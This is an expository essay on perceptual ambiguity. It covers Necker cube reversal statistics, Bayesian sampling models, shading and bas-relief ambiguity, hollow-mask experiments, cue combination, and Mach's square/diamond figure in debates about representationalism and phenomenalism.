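Bayes' rule assigns probabilities to scenes, and it could assign a probability of one half to each cube indefinitely. It doesn't explain why a viewer sees one cube, then the other, then the first again. Explaining that requires knowing how the reversals behave.

Stetza and Kayser (2026), in *Spontaneous perceptual reversals are accompanied by systematic changes in pupil size*, showed people the cube for 24 periods of 75 seconds and asked them to press a button at each reversal. A percept lasted 3.96 seconds on average (standard deviation 2.93). One orientation averaged 4.73 seconds and the other 3.16. Individual totals ranged from fewer than 60 reversals in the half hour to more than 1,200, and the analysis left out people with fewer than 120 or more than 900.

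Averages also vary between laboratories. In *Traveling EEG slow oscillation along the dorsal attention network* (2012), the durations fit a curve with a mean of about four seconds, while *Alpha Power Predicts Persistence of Bistable Perception* (2017) reports a mean of 8.87 seconds and a median of 5.94 among eight people. The shape of the distribution is more consistent. Most percepts last a few seconds, very short ones are rare, and a few last much longer. Both older studies describe this lopsided shape with a gamma distribution, while Stetza and Kayser found that the similar lognormal distribution fit their data best.

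Viewers have some control over the cube, but less than over the duck-rabbit. The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2014) reviews the experiments in *Can visual cognitive neuroscience learn anything from the philosophy of language?* People can speed up or slow down the reversals when asked, but they cannot stop them. The corner nearest to where someone looks tends to appear in front. Distracting people slows the reversals. The cube still reverses when its image stays fixed on the retina, so eye movements cannot be the whole explanation.

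An old explanation is that the mechanism behind the current percept tires, and the other one takes over until it tires in turn. Taylor and Aldridge raised two objections. First, if someone sees three forms of a figure, A, B and C, a tired A should not come back until B and C have each had a turn, so the order should be ABCABC. The reports in the earlier experiment more often ran in pairs, such as ABABCBCB. Second, if fatigue builds up, a reversal should become more likely the longer a percept has lasted. Four women spent 36 minutes a day for five days watching a sheet of Plasticene that looked either dented or bubbly, and pressed a switch while they saw dents. After the first moments of a percept, the chance of a reversal levelled off or even fell. This counts against simple fatigue, but it does not rule out a model that combines fatigue with random noise.

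### Reversals as samples

A newer group of theories explains reversals as a by-product of how the visual system estimates probabilities. Calculating the probability of every possible scene would take far too long, so the visual system might instead generate possible scenes at random, with probable scenes coming up more often. Statisticians also use this method, called sampling.

Schrater and Sundareswara applied the idea to the cube in 2006 and in a 2008 journal article. In their model, the visual system rapidly generates samples and keeps the highest-scoring one so far, which is what the viewer sees. The stored sample's score falls with time because the world changes and old interpretations become less reliable. Eventually a new sample scores higher and replaces it. The cube reverses if the new sample comes from the other peak; otherwise the viewer notices no change.

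To test this, Schrater and Sundareswara surrounded the cube with small solid-looking cubes that had only one reading. Eighteen people each saw 100 such displays while looking at a small sphere in the middle. When the surrounding cubes matched the view from above, they made little difference. When they matched the view from below, the share of "looking up" responses rose from 30% to 55%. If one treats these shares as probabilities, the surroundings nearly tripled the odds of that view. The durations also changed together as the model predicted, by about two seconds on average. Schrater and Sundareswara say the duration result was not a strong test, since many theories would predict that a helpful context makes a percept last longer.

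Moreno-Bote, Knill and Pouget (2011), in *Bayesian sampling in visual perception*, found a sharper one. If the share of time that a percept lasts really is a probability, shares should combine in the way probabilities do. Suppose that one cue by itself makes a percept last a fraction *f*₁ of the time, and another cue by itself makes it last *f*₂. With both cues together, the fraction should be

*f*₁*f*₂ / [*f*₁*f*₂ + (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)]

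For example, cues that give 70% and 60% separately should give about 78% together. The formula has no adjustable numbers, so nobody can tune it to fit the results.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues had seven people watch two sets of stripes slide over each other and report which set seemed to be behind. They varied the spacing of the stripes together with either their speed or the small difference between the two eyes' images. The formula closely predicted the fractions for the combined cues, whether the cues agreed or conflicted. A rival rule, in which only the stronger cue counts, fit poorly.

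They also built a simulated network that reversed at random and had realistic durations but broke the formula. So random reversals with realistic timing are not enough to show that the visual system samples from the right probabilities. This matters for the cube because the experiment used stripes rather than a cube. When other experimenters varied both the visual cues in a Necker cube and what they told people about it, the two influences did not combine as Bayes' rule requires. The results better fit a model in which people's expectations distort the sensory evidence itself.

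*Multistability and Perceptual Inference* (Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum, 2012) models binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees them by turns. The simulated image consists of many small patches. Each patch takes a random new value that depends on its neighbours and on what the eyes receive, so a switch begins in one place and spreads. This explains the lopsided distribution of durations without any extra assumption about memory. The waiting time for a single patch is random, but many patches have to switch in sequence, and the sum of their waiting times roughly follows a gamma distribution. The model also produces the patchwork images that people sometimes report during rivalry. Gershman and colleagues leave depth reversals for later work.

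Sampling is therefore a good explanation of the moving stripes and a promising one for the cube. The explanations also overlap. *Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making* lists fatigue, random fluctuation, sampling and combinations of them as accounts of reversals.

If the sampling theory is right, each percept is a sample of one scene with its own depths, and the uncertainty between the two cubes would appear only in the pattern of percepts over minutes. Gershman and colleagues count this as a weakness of their model, which keeps only the latest sample and so has no record of the uncertainty at any one moment. They suggest that a later stage in the brain might collect the samples, but they do not develop the idea.

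### Brain activity during a reversal

Reversals help neuroscientists separate brain activity that follows the stimulus from activity that follows the percept. In monkeys, about 20% of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, change their activity with the percept. In the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, 60 to 90% do.

Almost no one had recorded from single neurons in the corresponding human areas before *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys, 2025), which reports electrode recordings from four neurosurgical patients. The lateral occipital complex responds to shapes and objects. The patients viewed a face with one eye and a place with the other. One neuron fired strongly when the patient's perception changed from the place to the face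 and stopped when it changed back, although the pictures stayed the same. Most of the activity followed the percept in this way, but some neurons did not.

During rivalry, a program trained on the recordings could detect the new percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient reported it. Slow reactions probably don't account for a gap that long, because people in the 2012 study of the cube usually responded to an actual change in the figure in a little over a third of a second.

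Later work complicates the picture. In *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, Karapanagiotidis, Morland and colleagues (2026) measured magnetic signals from the brains of eleven people as they saw a display move in one direction or another. When the motion was real, the researchers could decode its direction from the signals almost perfectly. When the motion was illusory and its direction depended on the viewer, they could decode it from visual cortex signals only 56% of the time, just above chance. The percept leaves a weak trace there, at least in signals that pool many neurons.

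Regions outside the visual cortex also influence perceptual switching. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* (2026) found fewer spontaneous switches in people with stroke damage to part of the frontal lobe, even after controlling for the act of reporting. *The pupil response to perceptual switches* (2025) found that the pupil widens after a switch that matters for the viewer's task and narrows after one the viewer can ignore, so a switch affects the body even when nobody needs to report it.

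Wilson, Hecker and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Necker-cube reversals may not be that spontaneous*, looked for electrical signs that a percept is becoming unstable before it reverses. As the title suggests, they think a process in the brain precedes the reversals.

Together, these experiments support Wittgenstein's view that people really see something different after a reversal. But most of them used rivalry or motion, so applying their results to the cube requires a further inference.

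### Several readings without ambiguity

Koralus thinks it is a mistake to call the cube ambiguous, and that vision scientists do so because they treat "ambiguous" as if it meant "open to several interpretations".

He borrows a test from linguistics. "John went to the bank and so did Bill" can mean that both men went to a financial institution or that both went to a river. It cannot mean that John went to one and Bill to the other, because "bank" appears once and can take only one of its meanings at a time. By contrast, "the producer started the script" is unspecific about whether the producer started to read, write or produce it, so "the producer started the script and so did the actor" can be true if the producer began writing and the actor began reading. Such a crossed reading is a sign that an expression is unspecific.

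Koralus applies the test to the parts of the cube. He argues that the visual system finds depth in line drawings by detecting places where lines meet as they would at the corner of a box. It seems to do this one corner at a time, since people see depth in drawings of impossible objects, such as the Penrose triangle, whose corners could not fit together in space. The detectors might be ambiguous, with one for corners that point towards the viewer and a competing one for corners that point away. Or they might be unspecific, and register a corner in depth but not which way it points.

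If drawings like the Necker cube were ambiguous, nobody could see one corner pointing both ways in a single percept. Koralus says people can. His best examples are line drawings by the artist Josef Albers, in which the central corners seem to belong both to a solid that comes forward and to another that goes back. The philosopher Jay Atlas had earlier drawn two Necker cubes that share corners. He found that people normally see both cubes in the same orientation but can see them in opposite ones.

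Koralus also points out that some simple drawings of corners hardly ever reverse, even though the lines allow a second reading. It is not clear why, if every corner has two competing detectors. Koralus also cites pigeons trained to peck a button for a drawing of a box. They peck it when they see the box from another side too, which suggests that recognising a box does not require determining its orientation.

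He concludes that the Necker cube is not ambiguous, but that the duck-rabbit plausibly is, because recognising animals probably involves separate, competing mechanisms for ducks and rabbits. On his alternative model of the cube, the same detectors are active throughout, and shifts of attention determine which parts appear in front. He points out that the intervals between people's involuntary shifts of attention also follow a gamma distribution.

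People can see two side-by-side duck-rabbits as different animals, which is also a crossed reading, but this is not a counterexample because the two drawings are separate. Similarly, "bank" can have different meanings in "John went to the bank and Bill went to the bank" because the word occurs twice. The test needs a single item to play both roles, as the shared corners do in Atlas's figure.

The case for unspecific corners depends heavily on whether people see those corners pointing both ways at once. Koralus admits that the effect tends to disappear when one focuses on the middle of Albers's drawings. Someone might therefore see one reading of the corner while attending to one part of the figure, see the other reading a moment later, and mistake the two for a single percept. By the arithmetic above, a single percept would have to present the edge from A to B as both receding and coming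 forward by two units, which no edge can do. People do see impossible objects in drawings, so this doesn't refute the case, but it would be stronger if the crossed percept lasted when people looked steadily at the figure.

Even if Koralus is right, his conclusion is about an early stage of vision. A listener who knows that the producer is a writer will take "started the script" to mean "started writing the script", although the sentence doesn't specify this. Similarly, a detector that doesn't specify the direction of a corner can contribute to a percept in which the corner points towards the viewer.

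### What a single percept settles

There is good evidence that the percept usually settles which face is in front. Mount includes this in an account of what makes a figure reversible. The figure represents only one thing at a time, and the change from one to the other is nearly instant and never gradual. This fits most people's reports of the cube, in which the face with corner C doesn't drift slowly backwards through the page.

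Viewers do not always see the cube in a clear orientation. In *A different view on the Necker cube* (2017), people watched a lattice of nine cubes and could press a third key when they had no clear interpretation. In the 2017 study of the single cube, 9% of new percepts were returns to the orientation the viewer had just been seeing, so something presumably interrupted the percept without replacing it. At such moments the viewer may see only lines, or a cube with no settled front.

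An ordinary percept of the cube may be definite about which corners are nearer without specifying by how much. In the first cube, C is five units nearer than F. Someone who sees that cube sees that C is nearer but may be unable to tell whether the difference is five units or four and a half. Schrater and Sundareswara allow for this when they note that, within one peak, the visual system must still determine whether the corners form an exact cube.

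This gives the representationalist the difference in content needed to explain a reversal, because one experience presents C as nearer than F and the other presents F as nearer. A person could have either experience without the concept of a cube.

The cube also lets the phenomenalist tell the two percepts apart by saying "C looks nearer than F", which avoids the circularity of "looks like a duck". This leaves the question of whether a sense-datum can itself have depth, part of a dispute in which David Lewis used the reversing cube.

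The phenomenalist also has to distinguish the objects. Suppose a wire object hangs in front of Anna, and she looks at it with one eye from far away. It could be either cube, the crooked shape, or even a flat drawing, and her percept may be wrong about which. If she moves thirty degrees round to one side, the horizontal distance between corners A and C in her view becomes *x* cos 30° + *z* sin 30°, with *x* = 2 and *z* the depth of C. That is 0.73 units for the first cube, 2.73 for the second, and 1.73 for the flat drawing. For the crooked shape it is −0.77, which puts C on the other side of A. So a translation into terms of experience can distinguish the objects if it covers more than Anna's first look. The phenomenalist would still have to translate "if she moves thirty degrees round" into those terms, since it describes a body moving through space.

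## Shaded relief, hollow masks and conflicting depth cues

The Necker cube leaves depth open partly because a line drawing carries much less information about depth than an ordinary scene does. A depth cue is any feature of the light reaching the eyes, or of the eyes' position, that carries information about how far away things are or how they slant. *Pictorial depth cues* (1995) lists those that a single photograph can capture, including occlusion (one thing hiding part of another), shading, shadows, perspective and texture gradients, such as gravel that looks finer farther away. Two eyes add binocular disparity, the small difference between their images, and vergence, the angle at which they turn inwards to look at near things. Moving the head adds motion parallax, because near things shift across the view more than far ones.

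Someone might object that the duck-rabbit and the cube prove little because they are drawings, and that a solid object in good light is not ambiguous. Shading is a good way to test this objection because its mathematics is exact.

### What shading leaves open

Figures in a bas-relief stand out only slightly from the slab, yet from the front they can look as round as statues. In *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999) show two marble reliefs that rise five centimetres from the background but appear to have full depth. They prove that shading and shadows cannot reveal how far a sculptor has flattened a matte surface if the light and the surface colour change to match.

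A matte surface looks equally bright from every direction. Suppose the viewer and the light are both far away, and let *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*) be the distance of each point of the surface behind the page, as with the cube. For any numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, with *a* greater than zero, there is another surface *z* = *af*(*x*, *y*) + *bx* + *cy*. Here *a* stretches or flattens the relief, while *b* and *c* tilt it.

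To see why the two surfaces can look the same, let *r* be the fraction of light that the surface reflects at a point, and let *p* and *q* be its slopes there in the *x* and *y* directions. Let (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃) be an arrow that points the way the light travels and whose length is the light's strength. Then

brightness = *r*(*s*₃ − *ps*₁ − *qs*₂) / √(1 + *p*² + *q*²)

On the new surface the slopes are *ap* + *b* and *aq* + *c*. Now change the light to (*s*₁, *s*₂, *as*₃ + *bs*₁ + *cs*₂). When the new slopes and the new light go into the formula, the terms with *b* and *c* cancel, and the bracket comes out as exactly *a* times what it was. The square root has changed too, so the surface needs repainting with

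*r*′ = (*r*/*a*) × √[(1 + (*ap* + *b*)² + (*aq* + *c*)²) / (1 + *p*² + *q*²)]

This removes both the extra *a* and the change in the square root, and the brightness of every point is what it was before.

For example, suppose a roof-shaped ridge runs down a flat panel, and the whole panel reflects half the light. The right side of the ridge recedes one centimetre for every centimetre across, and the left side mirrors it. The light comes from the right, at 45 degrees to the line of sight, with the arrow (−1, 0, 1). Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = *c* = 0 makes the ridge stand out twice as far and changes the arrow to (−1, 0, 2), a light about 1.6 times as strong and about 27 degrees from the line of sight.

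| Part of the panel | Slope of the low ridge | Fraction reflected, low ridge | Slope of the tall ridge | Fraction reflected, tall ridge | Brightness of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat part | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Right side | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.395 | 0.707 |
| Left side | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.395 | 0 |

For the right side, the low ridge gives 0.5 × 2/√2 and the tall one gives 0.395 × 4/√5, and both come to 0.707. The light just grazes the left side in either case.

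Belhumeur and colleagues show that the same parts of the two surfaces also lie in shadow, and that the match holds for any number of lights. The repainting often makes little difference. They rendered a scan of a human head at half, full and one and a half times its depth, all with the same surface colour, and from the front the shading gave few clues to which was which. Leaving the colour unchanged fails at a tenth of the depth, as in Donatello's very low reliefs, where the shadows are accurate but the shading is not.

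Other information narrows the choice. If a viewer knows that the surface has one uniform colour, only two members of the family remain, the true shape and the same shape reversed in depth. This is the same ambiguity as the cube's, although cast shadows can sometimes separate the two shapes. Highlights also help because they depend on the depth of the relief, and light that bounces from one part of the object to another helps too.

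A small movement does little to reveal the shape. When the viewer is far away, turning the flattened head by 14 degrees gives nearly the same picture as turning the normal one by 7. This matters for the phenomenalist, whose translation relied on what Anna would see if she moved thirty degrees round the wire object. For small movements, the images fix the shape only if something else fixes the angle. Larger movements fix it without a known angle. According to Belhumeur and colleagues, three well-separated views of a rigid object are enough even from far away, and two are enough close up, where perspective affects the image. So the phenomenalist can list a long enough series of views and leave out the angles, though "rigid" describes physical objects and would itself need translating.

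### The light from above

Without other information, people tend to see a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom as a bump, and the same disc upside down as a dent. Light from above would produce the first kind of shading on a bump, whereas a dent would need light from below. The usual explanation is that the visual system treats light from above as more probable, which in Bayesian terms is a prior. *Where is the light?* (2009) estimated this prior for each person separately and found that it differed between people, with a peak above and to the left.

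*Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) showed that a little practice can change the assumption that light comes from above. In the experiment described in their conference abstract, *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004), people looked at shaded discs with one eye and judged whether each was a bump or a dent, which revealed the light direction they assumed. They then practised with discs they could also touch. The discs that felt like bumps were the ones that would look like bumps if the light were 30 degrees to one side of that direction. Afterwards their judgements by sight alone had shifted the same way, and so had their judgements of how light or dark a surface was in a different kind of picture, which they had not practised with.

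A follow-up by Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, explains what drives the learning. Eleven people learned by touch, using a device that pushes back on a finger to simulate bumps and dents. Eleven others had the same touch training but could also see the true depth with both eyes throughout, and they learned much less. A third group of ten touched nothing and saw the true depth only at the moments when the touch group would have felt it. They learned about as much as the touch group. Adams and colleagues conclude that people learn when they have to correct a wrong percept they have already formed, which they call an "oops" factor. People who saw the true depth from the start never formed the wrong percept.

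The change was still there days later, even though people had been under ordinary lighting in between, so it may be tied to the setting in which they learned it. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, a few hours of training led people to expect red light from roughly overhead and green light from ten degrees away.

It is unclear whether the discs came to look different or people only changed their answers. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* found the shift when people judged shapes, but not when they had to find an odd disc quickly among others. However, the effect on lightness judgements, which were not trained, is hard to explain as a change in how people answer questions about bumps. Even before training, the assumption is only a fallback. In an experiment by Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011), described in *The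 perception of shape from shading in a new light*, signs of the light's direction elsewhere in the picture influenced perceived shape more than the assumption did.

If the percept did change, this supports premise 1, that one stimulus allows several percepts, even though nobody had to see the disc flip. The same disc could look one way to a person in the morning and another way by the afternoon. A phenomenalist who translates "there is a bump here" as "it would look like a bump" must therefore specify both the lighting and the viewer's past. Adding "it would feel like a bump" helps, but the experiment used a machine to make people feel bumps that weren't there.

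### Hollow masks

The hollow side of a mask usually looks like an ordinary face with its nose pointing outwards if the viewer stands back and closes one eye. The illusion persists even when the viewer knows the mask is hollow. Richard Gregory, who studied it for decades, thought that the brain's knowledge of ordinary faces overrides the evidence that this one is inside out.

Króliczak, Heard and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociation of perception and action unmasked by the hollow-face illusion*, tested whether the illusion also affects hand movements. They mounted two copies of a woman's face on a plate, one bulging towards the viewer and one hollow, and stuck a small magnet on either the forehead or the cheek. The forehead was 5.5 centimetres in front of the plate on the ordinary mask and the same distance behind it on the hollow one. Viewing with both eyes would normally dispel the illusion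 within arm's reach, so the researchers blurred the view of one eye with a lens. They lit the hollow mask from below and the ordinary one from above so that the shadows matched.

Eight people marked on paper where the magnet seemed to be, pointed slowly at it, and flicked it off the mask as fast as they could. Their goggles went dark as soon as their hand moved, so they couldn't correct the movement by sight.

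In their drawings, participants placed the magnets on the hollow face in front of the plate, where an ordinary face would have them, and their slow pointing also ended in front of the plate. But their flicks went to the magnets' real positions, deep inside the mask. For the forehead magnet, the finger ended about seven centimetres behind where they saw it. Flicks to the hollow mask and to the ordinary one took different paths from the start, so participants were not just pushing forward until they hit something. Flicking didn't remove the illusion, because the drawings were the same before and after.

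The experiment has weaknesses. People missed the magnet on about half of the flicks at the illusory face, and on about 30% even when they had better light and no lens and could see that the mask was hollow. Flicking took about half a second and pointing more than a second and a half, so speed may matter more than the kind of movement. Króliczak and colleagues suspect that vergence guided the hand, but Hoffmann and Sebald (2007) found that the illusion affects vergence too, which weakens that explanation.

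Króliczak and colleagues take their result to support a theory of two visual systems, one for conscious perception and one for fast action. Briscoe, in *Another Look at the Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, disputes this use of illusions and argues that experience and action locate things in the same perceiver-centred frame of reference. The dispute affects how we interpret the content of the experience. If content is how things look, the experience incorrectly presented a face that sticks out. If content is whatever visual information guides behaviour, the flicks and the drawings support opposite conclusions about the same magnet, and it isn't clear which should count. The drawings seem the better guide, because they record how the mask looked, while the people flicking gave no sign of noticing the depth that guided their hands.

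The duck-rabbit is one stimulus that gives two percepts, whereas the masks are two different objects that give nearly the same percept. The masks are better evidence for premise 2, that appearance alone doesn't settle which object is present, because the viewer gets the object wrong. People did draw the illusory face as slightly flatter than the ordinary one. As with the wire object, further looks help. The hollow usually becomes visible if the viewer moves closer with both eyes open or someone turns on a bright lamp overhead.

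The percept can even combine the two depths. Yellott and Kaiwi (1979) projected a pattern of dots onto a hollow mask, using dots that appear to have depth when seen with two eyes. As van Ee, van Dam and Erkelens (2002) recount in *Bi-stability in perceived slant*, viewers saw the depth in the dots correctly but still saw the mask underneath with its depth reversed. So viewers were getting binocular information from that part of the mask, but it didn't correct the depth they saw in the face.

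### When two cues disagree

On a standard account of how people combine cues, they take a weighted average, and the weight of each cue depends on how reliable it is. The unreliability of a cue is its variance σ², the average squared error of the estimates that it gives. The weight of a cue is proportional to 1/σ², so for two cues

*w*₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁

Suppose that perspective gives a board's slant as 40 degrees, with a typical error of 5 degrees, and binocular disparity gives it as 30 degrees, with a typical error of 10. The variances are 25 and 100, so the inverse variances are 0.04 and 0.01, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38 degrees. Its variance is 1/(0.04 + 0.01) = 20, so its typical error is about 4.5 degrees, smaller than that of either cue alone. If the cues are unbiased and their errors are independent,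 no other weighted average has a lower variance.

*Learning in stereoscopic slant estimation* (van Ee 2001) suggests that people normally rely little on disparity to judge slant, but can learn to rely on it more by using information about their body position. In *Reweighting visual cues by touch* (van Beers, van Mierlo and colleagues 2011), people oriented an object to match a surface, then learned by touch whether they had got it right. The feedback always agreed with one of the two kinds of visual cue. After 52 trials in which the cues conflicted, the weight of the favoured cue had risen by 0.18 on average. In the example above, a change of that size in favour of disparity would move the estimate from 38 degrees to about 36. Unless touch made the cue itself more precise, the weights must depend on whether a cue has proved accurate as well as on how much its estimates vary.

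A weighted average always produces one answer, however badly the cues disagree. If perspective indicated a slant of 40 degrees one way and disparity 50 degrees the other way, the weights above would give 22 degrees, a slant that neither cue supports. Van Ee and colleagues tested what people see by showing them a grid on a large screen, with coloured filters that sent a different image to each eye. They varied the slants from perspective and disparity independently, each between 70 degrees one way and 70 degrees the other. After viewing each grid for ten seconds, people turned two lines on the screen to match the slant or slants they had seen.

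When perspective and disparity indicated similar slants, the five people in the main group saw one grid at an intermediate slant. When the two slants were very different, they saw both, one at a time. They generally saw the perspective slant first and the disparity slant a couple of seconds later. After that they could switch between the two by shifting their attention, but they couldn't prevent the grid from switching by itself. Charles Wheatstone, who invented the stereoscope, had described such reversals in 1852, writing that he knew of "nothing more wonderful, among the phenomena of perception".

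Whether people see a compromise or alternate between two percepts can differ between experiments. With a grid whose perspective suggested no slant, people reported two percepts even when the conflict was small, where most earlier experiments had found a compromise. Van Ee and colleagues suggest that their grids had unusually strong perspective, and that asking people to look for two percepts may have helped them see both. Before the experiment they had tried such stimuli on about 60 people. Roughly 30% saw both slants immediately, and the others saw only the one that fitted perspective until someone told them about the other. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 never saw it even with coaching, and two experienced researchers saw only the slant that fitted disparity. A later study, *Voluntarily controlled bi-stable slant perception of real and photographed surfaces*, moved from the screen to real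 surfaces, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to computer displays.

The stimulus does not contradict itself, because every grid in the experiment matched some possible object. The images were those that a trapezoid at the slant given by disparity would produce. They look contradictory only to someone who assumes that the grid is a rectangle, because perspective indicates slant only on some such assumption about shape. In the model that van Ee and colleagues favour, a viewer who strongly assumes that the grid is a rectangle sees the slant that fits perspective, and a viewer who relaxes the assumption sees a trapezoid slanting the other way. Each percept thus combines a shape with a slant, so people who switch between slants also switch between shapes.

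These viewers could use both eyes and had plenty of depth cues but still saw the same grid in two ways, which answers the objection that only drawings are ambiguous. However, a phenomenalist can describe these two percepts as easily as those of the cube, by saying which side looks nearer.

### How exact is seen depth?

"Looks nearer" is a comparison, and it is harder to say whether experience presents depths more exactly than that. The evidence comes mainly from photographs. In *Ambiguity and the 'mental eye' in pictorial relief*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2001) had four observers report the depth they saw in four pictures, using four different tasks. From each set of answers they reconstructed a surface, the relief the person seemed to see in the picture.

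*Pictorial surface attitude and local depth comparisons* (Koenderink, van Doorn and Kappers, 1996) reports an earlier experiment in which people did two tasks with the same picture. In one they judged how the pictured surface slanted at a point, and in the other they judged which of two points was nearer. Each set of answers fitted a smooth surface, and the two surfaces had much the same basic structure but differed in detail.

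In their 2001 experiment, Koenderink and colleagues found large differences between people doing the same task and between tasks done by the same person. Almost all of these differences disappeared once they allowed for the picture's ambiguity, meaning the changes in depth that its cues don't rule out. The bas-relief family is a well-known example of such changes.

Two reports of depth can look different and still agree, as an invented example shows. Take five points from left to right across a pictured torso, at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In one task, a person's answers put them at depths 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the middle point is nearest. In another task, the answers put them at 8, 5, 6, 11 and 20, so the point to the left of the middle is nearest. Each depth in the second task is twice the depth in the first plus three times *x*. The two reports therefore describe the same bulging surface,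 which is twice as deep and turned to one side in the second task. Koenderink and colleagues explain this kind of change by saying that the person has moved a "mental eye", as if looking at the pictured torso from another position.

The torso bulges in both lists, because the middle point lies in front of a straight line joining the two ends, and a positive *a* can never turn a bulge into a hollow. Reversing a Necker cube takes a negative *a*, so its two percepts differ by more than the two lists do. But which of two points is nearer can still change when *a* is positive, as the example shows, so even "C looks nearer than F" may be less secure for a photograph than it seemed for the cube.

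One conclusion is that seen depth has no exact values. On this view, an experience of the torso settles its shape only up to a transformation of this kind, just as a map without a scale settles a town's layout but not its size. Koenderink and van Doorn make a related proposal about visual space in general, treating the changes that the cues leave open as equivalent to moving an object in ordinary space, which alters its position but not its shape. In *Directing the mental eye in pictorial perception* (2000), Koenderink and colleagues argue that an observation counts as correct if the scene someone sees belongs to the class that fits the image, even if the actual scene is different. If that is right, the content of the experience is the whole class, and the experience does not specify which member is there.

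One could reply that the settings vary between tasks while the experience stays the same. The torso doesn't seem to swell or turn when someone switches tasks. Each task requires a number or a choice, and people may supply the missing stretch and tilt in whatever way the task encourages. If so, the variation is in their answers and doesn't show whether the experience was exact.

Experiments on colour and shape suggest that instructions can have a large effect on people's answers, but leave open how. O'Dea (2018), in *Art and Ambiguity*, reviews experiments in which Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves had people match patches of colour under different lighting. When told to make two patches look as if they came from the same piece of paper, people compensated well for the lighting. When told to match hue and saturation, they chose settings closer to the light that reached the eye. O'Dea thinks the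 two sets of answers came from different experiences. He argues that people can switch briefly between seeing a shadow on a white wall and seeing a patch of grey, much as they switch between the duck and the rabbit. If something similar happens with pictured depth, the experience varies with the task, as the idea of a mental eye also suggests.

The pattern in the settings doesn't decide between these views. People disagree almost only where the picture leaves depth open, as one would expect if experience left it open too. But a person with an exact experience who exaggerated every depth by a fifth, or misjudged which way was straight ahead, would make the same kind of errors. The only evidence in these experiments is what people report, so it would take other evidence to show whether the torso looked different. The fact that nobody noticed a change counts somewhat in favour of the reply,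 although people can easily miss a gradual change, and nobody in the 2001 study was watching for one.

The phenomenalist can accept either view of whether experience is exact about depth. If it is, the translation of "the nose sticks out three centimetres" can mention how far the nose looks to stick out. If it isn't, no single look specifies the distance, and the translation has to specify it another way, for example by what people would see if a ruler lay along the nose in profile.

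## Mach's figure: one shape seen as a square or a diamond

In most of the cases so far, the two percepts can't both be correct. An experience of a duck is incorrect if the animal is a rabbit, and a wire cube can't have both corner C and corner F nearest to the viewer. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ernst Mach described a square standing on one corner. People often see it as a diamond, but they can also see it as a square turned 45 degrees, and both percepts are correct.

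"Diamond" here means any four-sided figure with equal sides, and a regular diamond also has equal angles. Squares and regular diamonds are therefore the same shape. In *Ambiguous Figures and the Content of Experience*, Macpherson uses this fact to argue against the kind of representationalism that Michael Tye and Fred Dretske defend, which holds that nonconceptual content fixes phenomenal character and that science can explain how experiences come to have such content.

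### From the switch to a missing difference

Macpherson admits that the switch is less vivid than the cube's, so she offers evidence that it happens. The psychologist Stephen Palmer observed that people see a letter A rotated by 45 degrees as a tilted A, but generally see a square rotated by the same amount as an upright diamond. In other experiments, people had trouble recognising certain shapes after rotation. Palmer says these shapes lack a unique good intrinsic axis, which is a line determined by the figure's own symmetry or length. An A has one such axis and a square has several.

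In a more recent experiment, Krauze, Ceple and colleagues (2021, *Gaze Parameters in the Analysis of Ambiguous Geometric Shapes*) asked 86 people to call figures either "square" or "diamond". Fewer than 5% called an upright square a diamond, but 46.5% did so when it stood on a corner. A dot just outside one corner raised that share to 60.5%, while a dot just outside one side lowered it to 39.5%. The dot's position mattered less when it was farther from the shape. The best predictor of people's answers was what they had called the tilted figure without a dot.

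Answers like these might only show which word people prefer. Macpherson gives two reasons to think that a switch changes the experience itself. The first is that changing your judgement isn't enough to cause a switch. Judging that an A is tilted, or that it isn't, won't change how it looks, and two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. The second is that switches, unlike judgements, are partly outside the viewer's control. In a field of equilateral triangles, all of them, or whole clusters, seem to point the same way. If you manage to see one pointing in a new direction, its neighbours turn with it, and you can't see them pointing in random directions.

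If the experience changes, the representationalist must find a change in its content. Perhaps the viewer applies the concept of a square and then that of a diamond, but nonconceptual representationalists can't put those concepts into the content. Tye answers that concepts can influence how the visual system divides a figure into parts without being part of the resulting content. Orlandi (2011), in *Ambiguous Figures and Representationalism*, thinks that switching between ways of seeing a figure doesn't require sophisticated concepts, and that the nonconceptual content does change. In a passage that Uggé quotes, Orlandi also calls Tye's answer ad hoc, because if someone needs the concept to have the experience, it is hard to see what would show that the concept is only a cause of it.

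Macpherson likewise thinks that switches can probably occur without the relevant concepts. She borrows an imaginary case from the philosopher Alan Millar, in which a child fears ducks and is curious about rabbits but has the concept of neither. If the child sometimes reacted to the duck-rabbit with fear and sometimes with curiosity, that would be evidence that the drawing did not always look the same to the child. So she lets the representationalist appeal to nonconceptual content, and asks how that content could differ between the two experiences.

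On Tye's causal covariation theory, a perceiver's state represents that something is the case if, in optimal conditions, the state would occur when and only when it is the case, and because it is. For Dretske, a state represents something if natural selection gave it the function of carrying information about that thing. Ruth Millikan also appeals to function, but she thinks a state's function comes from how other parts of the organism use it.

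All three theories can explain the duck-rabbit. Duck-like shapes often appear without rabbit-like ones, so one state can respond to ducks and another to rabbits, and an animal might gain something different from each. Cubes in different orientations also occur separately. But every square is a regular diamond, so whatever squares cause, regular diamonds cause too. Natural selection could not have favoured a state for carrying information about squares but not about regular diamonds, and no organism could use information about one that wasn't information about the other.

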